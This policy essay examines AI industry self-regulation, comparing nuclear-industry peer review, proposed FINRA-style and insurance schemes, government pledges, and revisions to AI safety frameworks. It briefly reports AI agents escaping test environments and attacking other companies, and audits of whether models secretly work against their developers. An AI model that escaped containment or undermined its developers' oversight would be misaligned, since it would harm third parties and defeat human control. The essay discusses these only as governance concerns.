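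After an inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes the agency's finding the following spring that, for at least five months, control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties on shift. This behavior had therefore begun by about the time of INPO's inspection, when the plant was supposedly improving.

Six engineers from General Electric exposed it. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make its operators more professional by working alongside them. The engineers told the company's managers first, and when that failed they told the NRC. The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours.

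Even after this, the company at first went on treating the trouble as a local problem at the plant, and INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 that September. When inspectors presented further criticisms in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that the company had just reorganised. In December INPO insisted on seeing the company's interviews with staff, in which witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

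Pate then told the directors that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He asked the company to give his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners. By the end of January, senior management had accepted full responsibility, hired 29 people from outside the company and begun looking for an outsider to lead the nuclear business. That October, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed corporate management for failing to find and fix the problem. The commissioners later voted to let the plant restart.

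The company's costs came to about $250 million, including changes to the plant, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it made up at most 0.5% of the total. The company would have had much less to fear from a regulator that could only fine it than from one that could stop it from selling electricity.

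INPO was right about the company's management years before the shutdown, and Pate told the directors what their own executives had not. But INPO's inspectors missed the sleeping, and its warnings achieved little while the plant was still earning money. The insurer, NEIL, does not seem to have helped much either. It had been entitled to INPO's reports on the company's plants since November 1984, but Pate's long chronology mentions no action by it. An evaluator who works inside an AI company every day, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, would be in a position more like that of the six engineers than that of a visiting team.

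### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force. He and Gunningham later argued that economists had largely ignored self-regulation because they study individual companies rather than groups. They thought an industry can develop a morality of its own, though they also considered outside pressure and the role of the state. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, in which Gunningham studied Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if free riders are forced to comply. King and Lenox, who studied the same programme, were more sceptical than Rees.

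American plants became reliable. Ellis puts the typical plant at about 91% of its generating capability from 2007 to 2014. But a reliable plant is not necessarily safe, and INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every nuclear utility belonged to it, whereas King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical programme with non-members. Regulation also became stricter after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to anti-nuclear protesters and to tougher rules and enforcement.

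If the NRC was lax, INPO would deserve more of the credit. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". However, GAO's *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* found that long-standing safety problems got worse at some plants because the NRC trusted the operators' promises to fix them. INPO was inspecting those plants too, so peer pressure had not fixed the problems either.

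Something similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC inspectors feared corrosion and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked the reactor a few months later, they found a football-sized hole in its steel vessel. These cases suggest that peer pressure may be enough for most operators but that the worst ones improve only if the regulator is willing to close their plants.

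INPO may also have led the NRC to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, although the NRC still carried out thousands of other inspections. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the companies in private.

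The campaign group Public Citizen compared leaked INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 with the NRC's public ones and said the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found (Los Angeles Times, *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). The NRC replied that INPO's list would naturally be longer because INPO looks at matters beyond safety and public health. Nobody could independently confirm that the leaked reports were authentic. INPO has also complained that NRC staff were interfering in the management of plants, which led the NRC's chairman to request an investigation (Energy Daily, *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*).

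### Why AI developers would find INPO hard to copy

In his talk, subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis points out that utilities served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. A utility that spent an extra week on repairs lost a week's output, but its customers did not switch to the utility in the next state. A frontier AI developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival, and perhaps investors too.

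Competition also makes peer inspection awkward. INPO's teams include engineers from other utilities. An equivalent team at an AI company would include a rival's engineers, who could learn about unreleased models and how the company trained them. Independent inspectors would avoid this, but they might know less about the latest methods, and chief executives would no longer have to explain themselves to their peers. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. Oil & Gas Journal considers this risk greater for oil companies than for regulated utilities.

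Frontier developers also do not need a licence. If an AI company ignored its industry body, as Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO, the body could not turn to a regulator with the power to revoke the company's right to operate.

The two industries are more alike in fearing that one company's accident will hurt them all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole industry. But customers may find it easier to tell AI companies apart than reactors, in which case one company's accident could bring its rivals business. A nuclear operator also loses its reactor in a meltdown, while an AI developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital still has the model.

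Oil companies are a closer match to AI companies than nuclear utilities are, because they also compete and keep secrets. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a body like INPO. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* quotes the commission's description of such a body as "a supplement to government oversight".

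### Self-regulation with a government supervisor

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI industry body with the legal powers that INPO lacks, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, who must join and pay fees to fund it. It can fine brokers or ban them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

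For AI, Thomas wants Congress to create a new supervising agency and to require every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue to join a single body. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, could become that body. The body would write rules on catastrophic risks, including minimum testing periods before release. Small rule changes, such as an updated benchmark, could take effect immediately, and the agency would have a period to suspend them. The body could suspend a model that a member released without the required tests, and Thomas suggests that the agency should be able to go to court if the body failed to act.

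Thomas says compulsory membership "directly neutralizes the race to the bottom". No company could gain the 2 in the earlier payoff table by leaving the body and rushing. A company could still gain by staying in and cheating, so the rules would work only as well as the inspections that enforce them. They would also do little about a foreign developer outside Congress's reach.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Mark Thomas thinks so few companies would be easier to watch. He acknowledges that they could also dominate the body, and asks for independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The Peach Bottom case supports the last two, since stopping operators from sleeping on duty took both a tip from the engineers and an order from the NRC. In a forum post, Thomas says many details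 of his proposal are still unspecified.

### Regulation through insurers

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes using insurers instead. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But an insured company has less reason to prevent accidents, because it no longer pays for them, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts reduce risk more than moral hazard raises it.

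Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safety test that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of damage a year on average, so it is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so the test saves it only $50 million a year on average, and the company doesn't run it.

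Now suppose the law makes the company insure the full $100 billion. If the insurer charges exactly the expected cost, the premium is $1 billion without the test and $500 million with it. The company saves $500 million by spending $200 million, so it runs the test. But if the insurer can't check whether the company has run it, the premium is the same either way. The company then gains nothing from testing, so it has even less reason to test than it had without insurance.

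The premium reduction also depends on the amount of cover. Thomas notes that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million. At that limit, the test would reduce the premium by just $2.5 million.

Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself, and wants the government to make it compulsory for catastrophic risks. A mandate is less necessary for routine accidents, because customers already punish companies that sell them faulty products. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. Ideally, he would have a single specialised insurer cover the few major developers, preferably a mutual that they own together, as the utilities own NEIL.

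One reason to prefer a monopoly is that competing insurers can also race to the bottom. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and encouraging box-ticking or the hiding of information to avoid liability. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it would still belong to the companies it was supposed to discipline. At Peach Bottom, an insurer of that kind had a right to INPO's reports for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant.

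## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

American nuclear operators promised to police themselves while a regulator could still shut down their plants. AI developers have made similar promises directly to governments, but they have no comparable regulator. The best-known promises are eight commitments to the White House in 2023, a pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general).

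| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies at first | 6 companies |
| **Main promise** | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous | Set up internal controls and let outsiders check them |
| **Who checks** | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
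| **Penalty for a breach** | None | None | None |

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who found security flaws, and protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

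The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it didn't apply to a company's improvements to a weaker model. In September the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept these promises. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and so followed up with an executive order. Trump cancelled the order after he took office. The companies' promises remained in place, but the threat of regulation was weaker.

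At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. A few more companies joined later.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, which suggests that many signatories kept their promise to do so, though some of the 12 may not have signed. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check. Outsiders may never hear about the model, and the company decides which risks are intolerable. It can also rewrite its framework if a limit becomes inconvenient.

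### Scoring 16 companies on what they publish

Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

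Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it was also the last to sign, only five months before the cut-off. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps quiet about it would score zero, the same as a company that does nothing. A company that publishes an impressive policy might get full marks even if its staff ignore it.

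Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a decent reason to keep security details private, because those details could help someone steal model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something at little risk.

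Some points were also very easy to get. Companies that don't make audio or image models automatically met the commitment on labelling such material. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Without the labelling indicators and this one, the average would fall from 53% to about 45%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

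Every company scored had published information about what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities help sell a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered all the risks on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, could not. So companies were most open about capabilities, which buyers can test themselves, and least open about who inside the company can stop a release.

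All the evidence dates from before Trump cancelled Biden's order, so Wang and colleagues' scores can't show whether companies put less effort into their promises after the threat of regulation had faded. They may have, if Héritier and Eckert's finding about European industry applies to AI.

Other ratings have the same limitation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores developers every year on 100 indicators, including the data and computing power they use. Wang and colleagues reviewed such ratings and concluded that nearly all found large differences between companies, and that all lacked information about what happens inside the companies. On the first anniversary of the 2023 pledge, *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories directly. Six replied, though they too chose what to disclose. The magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming, labelling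 and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, received the six highest scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. In the chemical industry, by contrast, members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies outside it.

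King and Lenox measured emissions, while Wang and colleagues measured published evidence, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A chemical company with a full set of Responsible Care documents might also have scored well on 30 indicators about those documents, whatever its emissions.

The Forum may have helped its members by publishing technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to follow. It also affected the scores directly, because seven companies received a point for sharing information about risks largely because they were members. But this is only one of 30 indicators, and removing it would narrow the gap by only about 2 percentage points.

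The members may have scored higher because most of them build and sell the most capable general-purpose models. The White House wrote its commitments with such models in mind, and these companies were already publishing a lot about them. Company size is a less likely explanation. Larger companies have more lawyers, researchers and communications staff, so they may publish more, which could explain the scores of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. But size doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller at the time, came first and second, or why Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%.

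The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. But six of the seven early signatories were the companies that belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, and one company is too little evidence to tell whether membership mattered more than signing early.

King and Lenox could compare members with their own past performance, but nobody scored the AI companies before they signed. The Forum may therefore have made its members more open, or companies that were already open may have founded it. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after signing the White House commitments, so scoring them before and after they joined could have provided a small test.

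The scores are weak evidence against the simplest account of a race to the bottom. If competition reliably led developers to neglect their promises, the companies competing most directly to build the best model should have been among the worst. Those companies are members of the Forum, and they disclosed the most, perhaps because they were also competing for the trust of customers and governments. The scores don't measure how much safety work lay behind the disclosures, and competition could still have reduced that work.

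### The Accord's four layers

Three years after the first White House pledge, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another, which is one page long. By then, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of controls.

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. The main concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
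2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The third and fourth layers are the main advance on the 2023 pledge, in which the companies agreed to outside testing of their models but not to outside checks on whether their safety controls worked.

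It is doubtful that the companies have firmly promised any of this. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, points to the key wording, "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise. The firmer word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings.

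The document's terms are also loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky observes in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that it also leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only check whether the controls work as the company designed them to, much as Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems rather than emissions.

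Accounts of the Accord differ on how closely outside experts will work with the companies. Sanger writes that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process who could blow the whistle. National Law Review describes a weaker commitment, which an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy.

### Support and criticism

Supporters see the Accord as a workable start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. National Law Review adds that detailed government rules could soon be out of date, and that banks and manufacturers already rely on independent audits because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be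 enforced?*, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna also welcomed the auditors, but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

Khanna's change would matter a lot. INPO's private warnings had little effect at Peach Bottom until the regulator acted. An AI company's board committee is closer to the company than INPO was to the plant's operator, and its members may be reluctant to delay a valuable release.

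The former CFIUS negotiator's main criticism is that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. It adds no penalty for rushing, though it could make cheating easier to detect if the auditors are good and someone outside the company learns what they find.

Other critics, quoted by Nautilus, think the document mainly protects the companies. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, calls it an agreement "not to be regulated". He also points out that it contains nothing about pacing, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for pacing about two weeks earlier. The four layers concern how carefully a company works, and a company could adopt all of them without slowing down.

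If Marcus is right that the companies want to avoid regulation, Maxwell and colleagues' model implies that they make weak promises when the threat of regulation is weak. The Accord is less detailed than the 2023 pledge, even though The News International cites a September 2026 survey in which three-quarters of Americans said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. This would make sense if the companies expected little federal regulation from a president who opposes it. It is also possible that six rival companies and the White House could agree quickly only on something short.

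The Accord's closing remarks leave room for a law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." But the Accord sets no date or test for legislation, so under its terms, companies don't bring a law any closer by ignoring it.

### What could happen to a company that breaks its word

In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS, who used to work on AI policy at Google, says a broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include announcing a safety measure and not carrying it out. Mehta knows of no other important means of enforcement. He thinks companies are more strongly motivated by the need to win a sceptical public's trust and by the real worries of their staff.

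The FTC would have difficulty building a case on the Accord itself, because a company that has only said it "should" have a board committee hasn't clearly deceived anyone if it doesn't appoint one. Companies' later statements about how they are carrying out the Accord are easier to test. For example, a company's announcement that its auditor can read its source code is false if the auditor can't.

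Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise commitments and that companies publish what they have done about each one, for example six months after signing. But precise statements are the most likely to get a company into trouble with the FTC, so its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises a lot and delivers most of it is at greater risk of an FTC case than one that promises little.

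The News International also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who says that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done, and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company can pay for.

### Deadlines and auditors

The Accord has gained some deadlines since September. On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance.

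This is more follow-up than Wang and colleagues found for the 2023 commitments. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. But the dates don't determine how good the audit has to be, and the companies would set the minimum standards themselves.

Two commentaries from the audit business warn about that gap. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs an assessment firm, asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms would benefit if the government required accredited auditors, but the worry is reasonable. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so a quick, cheap and lenient auditor may win business from a thorough one. Auditors would then be in their own race to the bottom. A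 developer that wants to impress the public would prefer an auditor with a reputation for strictness, but only if the public can tell which auditors are strict.

OpenAI's first choices do not look lenient. On 16 November it signed agreements with four research organisations that it calls assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that this work supports its commitments under the Accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

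The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and says nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. That may understate the pressure on OpenAI, which California sued around the same time over its agents' attack on another company.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, matching a pledge by Anthropic. Critics say the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships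 over time. Thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, though not Altman's promise. If so, the six companies' pledge to the president was weaker than the one Altman had made on his own two weeks earlier.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. The team's access includes unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. This is far more than the published documents that Wang and colleagues had to rely on, and it would help to distinguish real safety work from symbolic compliance.

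Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The rules on talking to staff are stricter. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

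These rules would matter most if an employee wanted to report something management preferred to keep quiet, because management would hear about the conversation first. The engineers at Peach Bottom could at least go on to a regulator with the power to close the plant. Apollo's team can publish a critical report, but the Accord gives no agency the job of acting on it.

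## How AI companies have rewritten their own safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their safety frameworks since signing the Seoul pledge. They publish the new versions, so outsiders can compare the wording with the old versions and see whether the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for a change.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's online history that it wanted to offer an example for other companies to draw on.

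In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". He thinks rivals will match a careful company partly because they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the earlier payoff table leaves out a benefit of taking care.

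His evidence is his own experience. Recruits can reward only the practices they know about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them. Zvi's larger objection is that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

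Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He argues that it also does more to raise its rivals' standards, but he concedes that a company in second place can still raise them to some extent, which weakens the case for staying in front. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Amodei's examples, which include delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that Anthropic's choices involved sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

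The companies that followed Anthropic copied the basic structure of its policy, in which a developer has to add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Gallagher's group, the Midas Project, tracks how companies change and break their safety policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher finds Anthropic's structure in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI, though they vary in rigour and detail. xAI's first version, a draft from February 2025, left out the most and consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline set at Seoul.

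The followers also copied the practice of letting each company judge for itself whether it has kept its own rules. This is a weakness because no independent body can settle a dispute about a framework before the company releases the model.

Anthropic's example probably doesn't explain all of this copying. OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, before the Seoul summit, so it can't have been a response to the pledge companies made there. xAI was working to the Seoul deadline and might have published nothing without it.

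### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model became too dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop until they were.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

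Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself can differ greatly. One threshold covers AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a major government could not steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. It could carry out this whole plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

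Anthropic says it changed its promise because of a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

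Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admits that readers could easily think the commitments were binding.

Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause with two kinds of document. One of these, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments" and towards which it grades its own progress. One goal was to have an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom the company offers rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months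 early. One of the easier goals was to launch the security research projects. By April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

The other new document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it has to compare its safeguards with those of the other companies. In that case, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, also have to approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic later let the trust request such a review at other times and approve the choice of reviewers.

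Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. It set these out in an appendix to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the appendix was still in version 3.4 that July. In the table, "highly capable" means above the AI research threshold. The first three rows summarize the original wording, and the last row describes the situation they do not cover.

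| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| **Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, have contained the risk** | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
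| **Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost** | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| **One is close behind or ahead, and is careless or reveals too little to judge** | No promise to delay |

In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore still pauses after dropping its promise to do so, but outsiders now have less reason to count on the next delay.

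### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It described this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

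OpenAI did not say there what its safeguards would be more protective than. If it meant the rival's safeguards, any company that adopts such a clause would only have to be more careful than the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the rival has done the most damage. Once one company has released a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals' computers, a second such model may add little to the danger. The condition is partly reasonable, because withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere protects few people. But five companies could each correctly conclude that they were adding only a little risk, even if the total increase was significant.

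OpenAI loosened other parts of the framework in the same update. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, notes that OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and stopped listing "unknown unknowns", or dangers nobody has yet identified, as a separate category. The commentator objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only after such a danger became known.

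In August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release, because models had become dangerous enough to cause harm during development and testing.

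This time OpenAI made its rules stricter, for reasons that concerned its own models. For example, it had monitored only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

OpenAI's rewrite took time. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework's thresholds to the company's newest model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company, and public release.

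### Google's Deep Think update

A dispute over Google's Frontier Safety Framework arose from a model update rather than a change to the framework. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

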